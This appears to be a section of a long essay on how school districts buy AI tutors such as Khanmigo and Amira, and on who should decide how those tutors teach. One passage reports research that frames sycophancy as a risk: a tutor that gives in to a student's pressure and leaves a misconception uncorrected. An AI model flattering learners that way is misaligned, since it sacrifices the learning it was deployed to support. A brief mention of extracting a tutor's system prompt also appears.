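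Tenders specifically for AI tools seem to put privacy first. In one listed on BidNet Direct, a site for public contracts, a district would consider only products certified by 1EdTech, which sets technical standards for educational software. The district also wanted the tool to protect data, work with its existing systems and come with training for teachers. The summary of the Buffalo School District's *RFP 25-0627E4-090 AI Software* (2025) is much vaguer. Buffalo wanted a platform that uses AI "to enhance educational experiences", and gave companies 24 days to bid.

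Once a district has picked a product, the company usually has to sign a data agreement, fill in a security questionnaire and pass legal and privacy reviews, Stateline reports. Allentown insists that it owns pupils' chat logs and that nobody uses them to train AI models. Districts have good reasons to start with privacy, since it is a legal duty and a lawyer can check a privacy clause by reading it. Someone has to try a tutor to check how it teaches, ideally by playing a pupil who is stuck. Many districts can't test companies' claims about results, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*.

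### One vendor in ten

A district that does ask for evidence that an AI tool improves pupils' results will often get evidence about something else. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), a brief from an organisation that reviews American curricula, examined what ten providers of school materials said publicly about their AI products. Only one cited an outside evaluation of whether its tool improved results.

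Several of the others pointed to research on the same product from before it had any AI. They sometimes did so on the page advertising the AI version, which could lead a buyer to think the old results applied to the new feature. A company might have good evidence for its maths exercises, for example, and none for the chatbot it later added to them. Nearly every company also claimed that teachers trusted its product, usually without explaining how it knew.

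The ten companies were chosen to include large publishers, medium-sized ones and digital firms, so they were not a random sample. EdReports relied on public material, so it could have missed better evidence that companies showed only to districts that asked.

Buyers have also lost one source of independent advice. Common Sense Media had reviewed more than 2,800 products for their learning potential over ten years. In January 2026, it paused those reviews to focus on the risks AI products pose to children. EdReports found no standard way to compare the teaching quality of AI features, but it found several new projects that pair developers with independent researchers.

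### How Khanmigo spread

Khanmigo spread among schoolchildren before Khan Academy had tested it in a randomised trial. The number using it rose from 40,000 in the 2023–24 school year to 700,000 in 2024–25. DiCerbo told the news site K-12 Dive that this was the biggest one-year jump she had seen for any educational technology. In the later trial in Tennessee, pupils gained about as much as they would have without the tutor. Chris Agnew, who runs a Stanford research programme on AI in education, said districts were "flying blind" because the best data they had came from surveys and teachers' anecdotes.

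One of the early districts was Hobart, Indiana, which has about 4,000 pupils. Peggy Buffington is its superintendent, and Kristen Musall, who teaches there, stopped using Khanmigo in her geometry lessons. Khan Academy advertises its district partnership as including a "24/7 Socratic tutor", so a buyer can see the teaching method in the description, but it comes as part of the package. A teacher who dislikes the method can leave the tutor out of her lessons, but she can't buy a version that starts with worked examples.

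Arizona's education department spent $1.5 million to offer Khanmigo in 40 districts. Its elected superintendent, Tom Horne, justified the purchase to Tucson Weekly by saying that Khanmigo costs $15 per pupil per year, far less than human tutoring, and "does not enable cheating". He also imagined that pupils who scored 70 per cent on a test would use the tutor to learn what they had missed, so that everyone could start the next grade having mastered 90 per cent of the material.

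Horne did care how the tutor behaves. He valued its rule against giving answers mainly because it keeps pupils honest, and his hope for better results rests on mastery learning, which depends more on tests and exercises than on Socratic questions. Tucson Weekly offered as proof three Mesa schools whose state grades had risen from D to C since they got Khanmigo. This is weak evidence without a comparison to similar schools, since a school's grade can rise for many reasons.

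State money paid for much of the expansion of Khanmigo and of Amira, an AI reading tutor that listens to children read aloud. Most of the figures below come from *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026).

| State | Tutor | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Khanmigo | $1.5 million |
| Iowa | Amira | $3 million in 2024, then another $2.5 million |
| Louisiana | Amira | $3.6 million of pandemic relief |
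| New Mexico | Amira | About $2.7 million a year |
| North Carolina | Khanmigo | $500,000 for 2027, after lawmakers first proposed $10 million |

An elected body can delay a purchase, as New Hampshire's Executive Council did in May 2024. The council, which approves contracts, put off a $2.3 million deal for Khanmigo because members wanted more time to review the software, according to Reaching Higher NH's *NHED moves to bring AI into classrooms across New Hampshire* (2024). The money would have come from pandemic relief. The state later offered the tutor to grades 5 to 12, according to Khan Academy's *Announcing free Khanmigo for New Hampshire*.

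Outside money also makes a purchase easier to approve. In Oklahoma, local donors have brought the price for 2026–27 down to $2 or $5 per pupil (Khan Academy's *Oklahoma Districts Invited to Join a Reimagined, AI-Powered Learning Experience*). In March 2026, the board in Broward County, Florida, considered a deal for free middle-school licences worth about $450,000 in return for taking part in a study of Khan Academy's effectiveness. According to the cover sheet of the School Board of Broward County's *Khan Academy Inc* (2026), lawyers have approved the agreement, it costs nothing and it serves the goal of algebra proficiency. The sheet refers members to an attached summary for the reasons and expected results. The study might produce the evidence that buyers lack, though Khan Academy is both the subject of the study and the supplier of the free licences.

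### What the contract fixes

The paperwork for these tutors mostly covers student numbers, services and data. In one order, a school bought help setting up accounts, reports for administrators, technical support and training from Khan Academy for 400 eighth-graders at $10 each. The rest of the agreement is Khan Academy's own terms of service and a separate addendum for Khanmigo. Khan Academy's *Student Data Privacy Addendum* (2025), also its own form, covers the protection of pupils' personal information.

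Other companies do much the same. MagicSchool's *Order Form for Thomas Metcalf School* (2025) makes the sale subject to MagicSchool's terms of service unless the two sides have signed another agreement, and requires the service to follow the company's posted privacy policies. A large district has the lawyers to negotiate different terms, but a single school will probably sign the form it receives.

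When a contract leaves the teaching method open, the company can change it during the contract, whereas a printed textbook stays the same once bought. The company can rewrite the system prompt or switch to another model overnight, and the model's supplier can retrain it. Most of these changes are probably improvements, like the one that halved the number of answers Khanmigo gave away in a product test.

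The redesigned Khanmigo, which offers help without being asked, was a much larger change. Khan Academy moved some existing partner districts to the new platform before its general launch in July 2026. Khan Academy's renewal guide for districts for the following school year described better reports, more motivating features and easier ways to adapt work for different pupils. It listed "research-backed content and pedagogy" under "What's staying the same".

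That is defensible if "pedagogy" means a general commitment to mastery and active learning, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know when the tutor will now explain something. According to the guide, districts should review the changes and sign the contract if they are "aligned", so they can object at renewal. In practice, they must either accept the new tutor or lose the whole service, and a district that misses the deadline may lose its account setup just before the school year starts.

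### What Los Angeles overlooked

A district also has to judge whether the company will still exist next year. In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district launched "Ed", a chatbot that was supposed to be a personal assistant for every pupil, directing them to assignments and learning software. Its developer, AllHere, was a small company known for text messages that encouraged school attendance. AllHere laid off most of its staff within about three months, and the district, which had paid $3 million, took the chatbot offline. The company later filed for bankruptcy, and prosecutors charged its founder with fraud.

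Washington's rule about five previous states would have excluded a company like AllHere, but also every promising newcomer. A small pilot like Sumner County's also limits the damage, because the district finds out whether the product works before depending on it.

The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024) covers both this case and one in San Diego, where board members had approved an AI essay-grading tool without realising it, because it was part of a larger software contract. Stephen Aguilar, a researcher quoted in the article, thought AI companies should have to "prove out that what they're selling is worth the investment". The Los Angeles district announced a tutor-like assistant for hundreds of thousands of pupils before anyone could have shown its value.

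### Paying for results

Districts normally pay for licences whether or not pupils use them. In Utah, only 249 of 8,036 young children at risk of falling behind in reading used Amira for the recommended time. An outcomes-based contract shifts some of the financial risk to the company. The two sides agree on a measure, a target and the share of the price that depends on reaching the target.

Duval County, Florida, signed a contract like this with Amira in 2024. It covered about 2,600 pupils in grades 2 to 4 reading below grade level, and half of the $100,000 price, about $19 per pupil, depended on their progress. More than 1,200 met their goals for oral reading fluency (reading aloud quickly and accurately). Jacobson reports that this was more than expected under the contract. This result doesn't show that Amira caused the progress, because the children also had teachers and some would have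 met their goals anyway.

A payment like this will favour a teaching philosophy even though its terms don't specify one. Wendy Graham, a teacher and parent in New Mexico, watched Amira stop her daughter at the word "usually" and spend time on its meaning, although the girl knew the word and had only misread it. A company paid for fluency would have a reason to correct the word and move on. That would have suited this child, but the company would have the same reason to move on with a child who didn't know the word.

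Suppose a district pays the company a bonus for each maths pupil who can solve equations like 3x + 5 = 20 in an end-of-term test. The company would have good reason to demonstrate the method and then set similar equations until pupils reliably got them right. This is explicit instruction with a mastery rule, and it would probably be good teaching for beginners. But the company would earn nothing extra if a pupil could also explain why the method works, or spent an afternoon investigating equations with no solution. It would have the least reason to encourage learner autonomy, since a pupil who chose a goal outside the test would cost it money.

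A different test would change the incentive. If the district paid for pupils who could write their own equation for an unfamiliar situation three months later, a company might earn more by letting them struggle first, as Kapur recommends. The panel that reviewed Project Follow Through made a similar point about the project's achievement test. Whoever picks the test in an outcomes-based contract therefore has more influence over the teaching than anyone else in the purchase, and will probably pick one that the district already uses.

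### Unions and parents ask for a say

The AFT, the second-largest American teachers' union, has tried to influence AI companies by working with them. In 2025, the union and its New York City affiliate set up the National Academy for AI Instruction to train teachers, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026, the AFT published standards that a district can add to its contract with an AI company, and Microsoft agreed to them. Anthropic has since agreed to them too.

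The standards' ten principles forbid companies from training models on pupils' or teachers' data, require them to report a data breach within 72 hours, and let a district end the contract and seek damages if the company breaks the terms, according to Keierleber in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. They also ban chatbots designed to make pupils emotionally attached to the chatbot. Since that rule covers how a chatbot behaves, a contract could in principle also cover how it teaches. By early December, about two dozen districts had told Microsoft they were interested.

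On 2 December, Microsoft added a guide for parents on how its AI tools work in schools and what teachers can control. Kelly Clancy, a mother of three in Brooklyn who campaigns for a moratorium on AI in classrooms, called the new standards "a giant nothingburger" because they did too little about AI's effects on learning and well-being. Her criticism is fair about learning, because a tutor could satisfy the rules on data and attachment while doing every pupil's homework. The union's position is also awkward, since both companies that have accepted its standards help pay for its academy, though legally binding terms are worth more to a district than a promise.

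Parents have had more success stopping purchases. In December 2024, New York City's financial watchdog objected to a $1.9 million contract with EPS Learning for an AI reading tutor. The city withdrew the contract the next day, hours before the panel was due to vote (Chalkbeat's *NYC withdraws $1.9 million proposal for AI reading tutor*, 2024). The following October, the panel did not approve contracts with three AI suppliers, including EPS. Haimson had urged it to wait for privacy protections and peer-reviewed evidence that the tools help pupils learn (*Good news! AI contracts did not get approved last night*, 2025).

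Haimson, who co-chairs a parents' privacy group, also sat on a working group that was supposed to write the city's rules on AI. She says the group asked for a list of the AI products in schools, and an official refused because of non-disclosure agreements with the companies. If she is right, parents could not have found out which tutors their children used, let alone how those tutors taught.

In August 2026, the panel rejected a $1.65 million contract with Oracle, partly over AI spending, although officials said the deal included no AI tools (Chalkbeat's *AI backlash hits NYC school IT systems*). In September, the city announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools that pupils use in elementary and middle schools. Los Angeles followed with restrictions for all ages. These decisions give parents a say in whether children get an AI tutor, but they apply equally to a tutor that starts with a worked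 example and one that never gives an answer.

### Tools that nobody has to buy

Much of this process applies only when a district buys something. EdReports found that AI products for individual tutoring, writing and translation are the least likely to go through a district's standard adoption process. They are often free, and families usually pay for those that aren't. Many don't follow a state's standards or any particular curriculum. A pupil can use ChatGPT's study mode at home, for example, even though no committee has scored it.

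School systems sometimes still decide whether to allow a free product. Broward's free licences went to the board, and Chicago has blocked unapproved AI products on its school network since December 2025. But a product can also become free to teachers while officials are still reviewing it. Six days after New Hampshire's councillors asked for more time to review Khanmigo, Microsoft and Khan Academy made the teachers' version free throughout the United States. Any teacher could then use Khanmigo, though the pupils' tutor still needed a contract.

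AI is harder for schools to refuse when a company adds it to a product they already have. Administrators then have to decide whether to turn off something they never chose, as with Gemini in Google Classroom, which is on by default. Officials in Los Angeles disabled the AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices. Google then said that districts opting out of its AI features would lose access to its search engine, and 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate.

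## Who ought to decide how an AI tutor teaches?

School officials who turn off an AI feature they never chose are claiming a right to decide how their pupils learn. Governments, parents, teachers and AI companies all make similar claims, and no trial of hints and worked examples can show whose should prevail. In her 1987 book *Democratic Education*, the political philosopher Amy Gutmann asked more broadly who should have authority over the education of a democracy's citizens. Her answer covers nearly everyone who now wants a say in AI tutors.

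### Gutmann's division of authority

In the book review *Republican Citizenship in a Democratic Society*, Sherry (1988) describes three theories that Gutmann rejected. In the "family state", the government decides what a good life is and teaches children to want it. In the "state of families", parents have complete control. In the "state of individuals", professional educators stay neutral and try to leave children as many choices as possible.

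Gutmann found something right in each theory, but wouldn't let any one group make the whole decision. She thought it undemocratic for a government to impose even a correct view of the good life on people it has not persuaded. Some parents, such as racist ones, can't be relied on to teach their children to reason about other views. Strictly neutral educators would neglect things a society can reasonably want from its schools, such as good character.

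Her alternative is democratic control with two limits. Citizens and their representatives may choose a policy, even a mistaken one, as long as it doesn't stifle children's ability to think critically about different ways of life or exclude some children from an adequate education. In the United States, she would have Congress set minimum standards and let states and local governments add to them. Teachers would stop majorities from using the curriculum only to pass on their own beliefs.

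These limits leave most questions about tutoring open, since neither worked examples nor guiding questions stifle critical thinking. A tutor that helped only the pupils who had already understood the lesson might break the rule against exclusion if a school relied on it to give all pupils extra help. Otherwise, Gutmann's theory would allow a legislature to choose hints over examples even if that were the wrong choice. This is uncomfortable because the children affected by the mistake can't vote.

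### Four claims to decide

The case for elected government is partly practical. Only a government can bind every company at once, and voters can replace it, though few will ever hear that officials have taken a position on a teaching method such as worked examples. Gutmann thought that arguing in public about schools helps people understand education, and one another, better than leaving the decisions to experts would. But she worried that a national government with sole control would bureaucratise schools until democratic control meant little.

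Parents can cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives them "a prior right to choose the kind of education" their children receive, as O'Hear notes in *Family and state in education*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues in *Parental Rights* that parents' authority comes from the parent–child relationship, not from the state. Galston (2012) makes a more moderate case in *Parents, Government, and Children*. He thinks people have an interest in living by their deepest beliefs, including in how they raise their children, within limits set by the child's separate existence and the needs of civil order.

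The philosopher Ebels-Duggan criticises Gutmann in *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, though she too values respect between citizens who disagree. She thinks any schooling will convey some view of what matters. For example, a teacher who tries to be even-handed by presenting the army as one career among many contradicts pacifist parents, who think joining it is wrong. If neutral schooling is impossible, somebody must choose the outlook that children learn, and Ebels-Duggan would generally let parents choose it, provided that children also learn about other views and respect the people who hold them.

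Her argument is about values, so it is much weaker for algebra. Few families feel strongly about whether a tutor should solve 2x + 3 = 11 before asking a child to try 3x + 5 = 20. The argument is stronger when a tutor discusses religion or history, or encourages children to question what adults tell them. Software also makes parental choice more practical, because an AI tutor could follow thirty families' instructions in one class, which a teacher could not do. But the teacher would then have little idea what help each pupil had been getting.

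Teachers are best placed to know each student. They know who missed the lesson, and they can often tell whether a student who says "I don't know" is bored or in despair. They also have to consider the rest of the class. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of views on AI in schools, students tended to favour whatever made learning easy, comfortable and private, such as working in groups with friends. Teachers cared more about effective learning and a classroom where nobody was afraid of making mistakes.

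Gutmann warned that professionals with too little autonomy suffer "the ossification of office" and those with too much "the insolence of office". Teachers have too little if they can only assign exercises on a tutor that someone else has configured. But experienced teachers often disagree about how much help a pupil needs, so if each could configure the tutor freely, the help a child received would depend heavily on which teacher they had.

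Companies know best what their models can do reliably. They can correct a fault for every user within hours, and they may face lawsuits and lose customers if a product harms a child. It would be unfair to blame a company for behaviour it couldn't change, and a small company can't maintain a different tutor for every school district. These are good reasons to let companies control safety and accuracy, but they don't give companies special authority over what education is for.

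Companies' interests can also conflict with pupils' learning. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) argues that training a model to satisfy users works against the correction that learners often need. It proposes a test in which researchers keep a student's misconception the same while varying the kind of pressure on the tutor to agree and how confident the student sounds. A tutor that gives in may please the student but leave the misconception uncorrected.

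In a later essay, *Democracy & democratic education*, Gutmann (1993) accepted that a government can hire private bodies to run schools, or even police forces, but argued that the government stays responsible for their public purposes. By the same reasoning, a school system that buys an AI tutor is responsible for how it teaches.

Dividing authority along Gutmann's lines seems better than giving any one group the whole decision. Elected bodies should set the aims and forbid clear harms. Teachers should choose the method for their classes. Parents should have the main say at home and hand it over to their children as the children grow up. Companies should control the parts of the tutor they are held responsible for.

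### Can evidence decide?

The educational philosopher Gert Biesta thinks research alone can't identify the best way to teach. If he is right, it matters more who has the authority to decide. In *Good education in an age of measurement*, Biesta (2008) borrows David Hume's point that facts by themselves never tell us what ought to be. "Effective" describes how dependably a method produces some result, not which result to aim for, so Biesta wants people to ask "Effective for what?" and "Effective for whom?"

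Suppose a perfect trial compared two tutors and found these average marks out of 100. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Next week's test on familiar equations | Unfamiliar problems, solved alone three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 80 | 30 |
| Tutor B | 70 | 45 |

To choose between them, a school has to decide how much each result matters. If w is the weight it gives to next week's test, from 0 to 1, the overall scores are:

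Tutor A: 80w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 50w

Tutor B: 70w + 45(1 − w) = 45 + 25w

Tutor A ranks higher if w is above 0.6, and Tutor B ranks higher if it is below. A bigger trial would make the marks more precise, but the school would still have to decide what w should be. Research on problem-based medical courses found a real trade-off of this kind.

The evidence can still narrow the choice. If Tutor A had done better on both measures, nobody who cared only about those two results could reasonably choose Tutor B. Similarly, only someone who valued finished homework over learning would prefer the Turkish trial's answer-giving chatbot to a textbook.

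Biesta divides the purposes of education into qualification (gaining knowledge and skills), socialisation (joining a society and its traditions) and subjectification (becoming an independent person). Mathematics can serve all three. A pupil who learns to solve equations also learns that their society takes mathematics seriously, and may become better able to question common sense. These purposes can conflict, and Biesta thinks a less effective method is sometimes preferable because it gives students room to explore their own ways of thinking.

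Supporters of a knowledge-rich curriculum, a detailed plan of what pupils should know and in what order, reply that knowledge serves all of these aims. Surma, Vanhees and colleagues argue in *Developing Curriculum for Deep Thinking* (2025) that people can't think critically or solve problems without knowing a good deal about the subject, and that the best way to practise a skill often doesn't look like the skill itself. Shared knowledge also lets citizens follow a public debate, and children who don't pick it up at home depend on school for it. Paul Kirschner, who co-wrote both the book and the 2006 attack on minimal guidance, went further when he told Panke in an interview, published in *Knowledge-Rich Curriculum as a Human Right*, that "Good education is apolitical."

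Surma and colleagues are right that a school can't teach problem-solving instead of knowledge. But knowledge can be necessary for every aim without being enough for any of them. Two tutors' pupils could know the same facts but differ in how willing they are to tackle a new problem. Surma and colleagues themselves say that society should debate which knowledge to teach, which is a political question. Their argument doesn't settle how to teach, either. Kirschner told Panke that a knowledge-rich curriculum rests mainly on explicit teaching, but also that it "is not a way of teaching".

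Gutmann's essay describes a Brooklyn high school teacher who asked his class whether the United States was right to bomb Hiroshima, and kept asking "Why?" and "How do you know?" Gutmann valued the lesson mainly for making students more willing and able to argue respectfully with one another about politics, and only secondarily for teaching them about the war. She would still have had a reason to prefer the discussion if a lecture had produced slightly better marks on a history test. Surma and colleagues could fairly answer that students who knew nothing about the war would have had little to base their arguments on.

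Even when people agree on an aim, they have to choose when to measure it. Surma and colleagues report that earlier trials of building pupils' background knowledge found little or no effect. A 2023 evaluation of American charter schools that use such a curriculum followed children for four to seven years and found a gain of 16 percentile points in reading. This isn't conclusive, because the schools may have differed from others in more than their curriculum. But a government that judged the approach after one year might have dropped it.

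### Is a neutral tutor possible?

A tutor has little room to stay neutral, even when people disagree about the aims and neutrality looks attractive. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which is about how AI should handle political questions, concludes that it seems impossible to take no view at all without refusing to answer. Neutrality is even harder for a tutor, because a chatbot can put both sides of a political argument into one reply, but a tutor has to either show a beginner the worked example first or not.

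If a panel of experts decides, someone still has to choose the experts. The panel behind *How AI Systems Think About Education* came from fields such as educational science, media education and inclusion research. Its members agreed that AI systems should support learning in a constructivist way and rejected "purely instructionist" approaches. In one scenario representing constructivism, the AI showed examples and asked what pattern the learner noticed. In the opposite scenario, it explained the rule completely before any practice, which is how many supporters of explicit instruction would start. Those supporters would also reject teaching that consisted only of telling, but a panel that included Kirschner and Sweller would be unlikely to have reached the same consensus.

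Another option is to let the learner or teacher pick a teaching style from a menu. Google's training of models to follow teaching instructions makes something like this feasible. Somebody would still have to write the menu and decide what the tutor does for the many people who never open it. Requiring pupils to choose before they start would itself favor learner autonomy. Ebels-Duggan's point about careers also applies here, because presenting every style as equally good implies that the choice is a matter of taste, which a cognitive load theorist would dispute in the case of beginners.

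A single default is also biased. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training on human feedback tends to aim at average preferences and smooth over legitimate differences unless institutions commit to preserving them. A menu of teaching approaches preserves those differences better than an average does. But if no option can be neutral, it matters more that people can find out who set the default and get it changed.

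### Four remedies

The easiest reform would be for companies to publish their system prompts and state plainly when the tutor explains, when it asks and when it gives the answer. *How AI Systems Think About Education* says that understanding which positions models take is essential for responsible deployment, though it proposes measuring those positions, not publishing prompts. Publication would let outsiders object to a particular rule, as they could with Anderson's tutors. Companies would lose some secrecy, and pupils might learn which phrases unlock an answer, but secrecy offers little protection, since Simon Willison extracted study mode's prompt on the day the feature came out. Because a prompt doesn't reveal the habits a model learned in training, companies should also publish the tutor's replies to a fixed set of messages from stuck pupils, and update them whenever the prompt or the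 model changes.

Controls would let teachers change how an AI tutor teaches, which publication alone does not, and they need not be expensive to build. *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025) describes a software-engineering tutor whose designers set its behaviour with prompts and selected course material, without costly retraining. The tutor explained concepts and asked questions but didn't solve tasks outright. Teachers liked its consistency, but the evaluation had only 13 participants, and their praise doesn't show that anyone learned more.

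The main drawback of letting teachers decide would be the time it takes. A teacher with five classes won't adjust twenty settings before each lesson, and most will probably keep whatever the company chose. A single switch that tells the tutor whether a topic is new to the class might be enough. For a new topic, the tutor would begin with a worked example of a similar problem. Otherwise, it would have the pupil attempt the problem first.

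Public standards reach further because they can bind companies that have no interest in offering teachers a choice. UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* calls for shared international thinking about teaching methods and governance, which is too vague to guide how a tutor teaches. England's government has been far more specific. Its standards forbid showing complete worked examples by default, and if that rule is a mistake, it affects every child who uses a compliant product. Gutmann's idea of minimum standards suggests a safer approach. A government could forbid tutors to do a pupil's assigned work and require companies to test what pupils can do without the tutor, but let teachers decide whether pupils see examples before attempting problems.

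School systems can ask companies how their tutors teach without waiting for a national standard. The Federation of American Scientists wants procurement rules to protect pupils' safety, and those rules could also require companies to state a teaching method. A general question about theory, like Washington State's, is too easy to satisfy. Buyers should instead ask what the tutor does when a beginner has said "I don't know" three times, and then test it. They should also write the answer into the contract, with a right to end the contract if the answer changes. This would take staff time that small districts may not have, and the paperwork would favour large companies. It also wouldn't cover the chatbots that pupils use at home.
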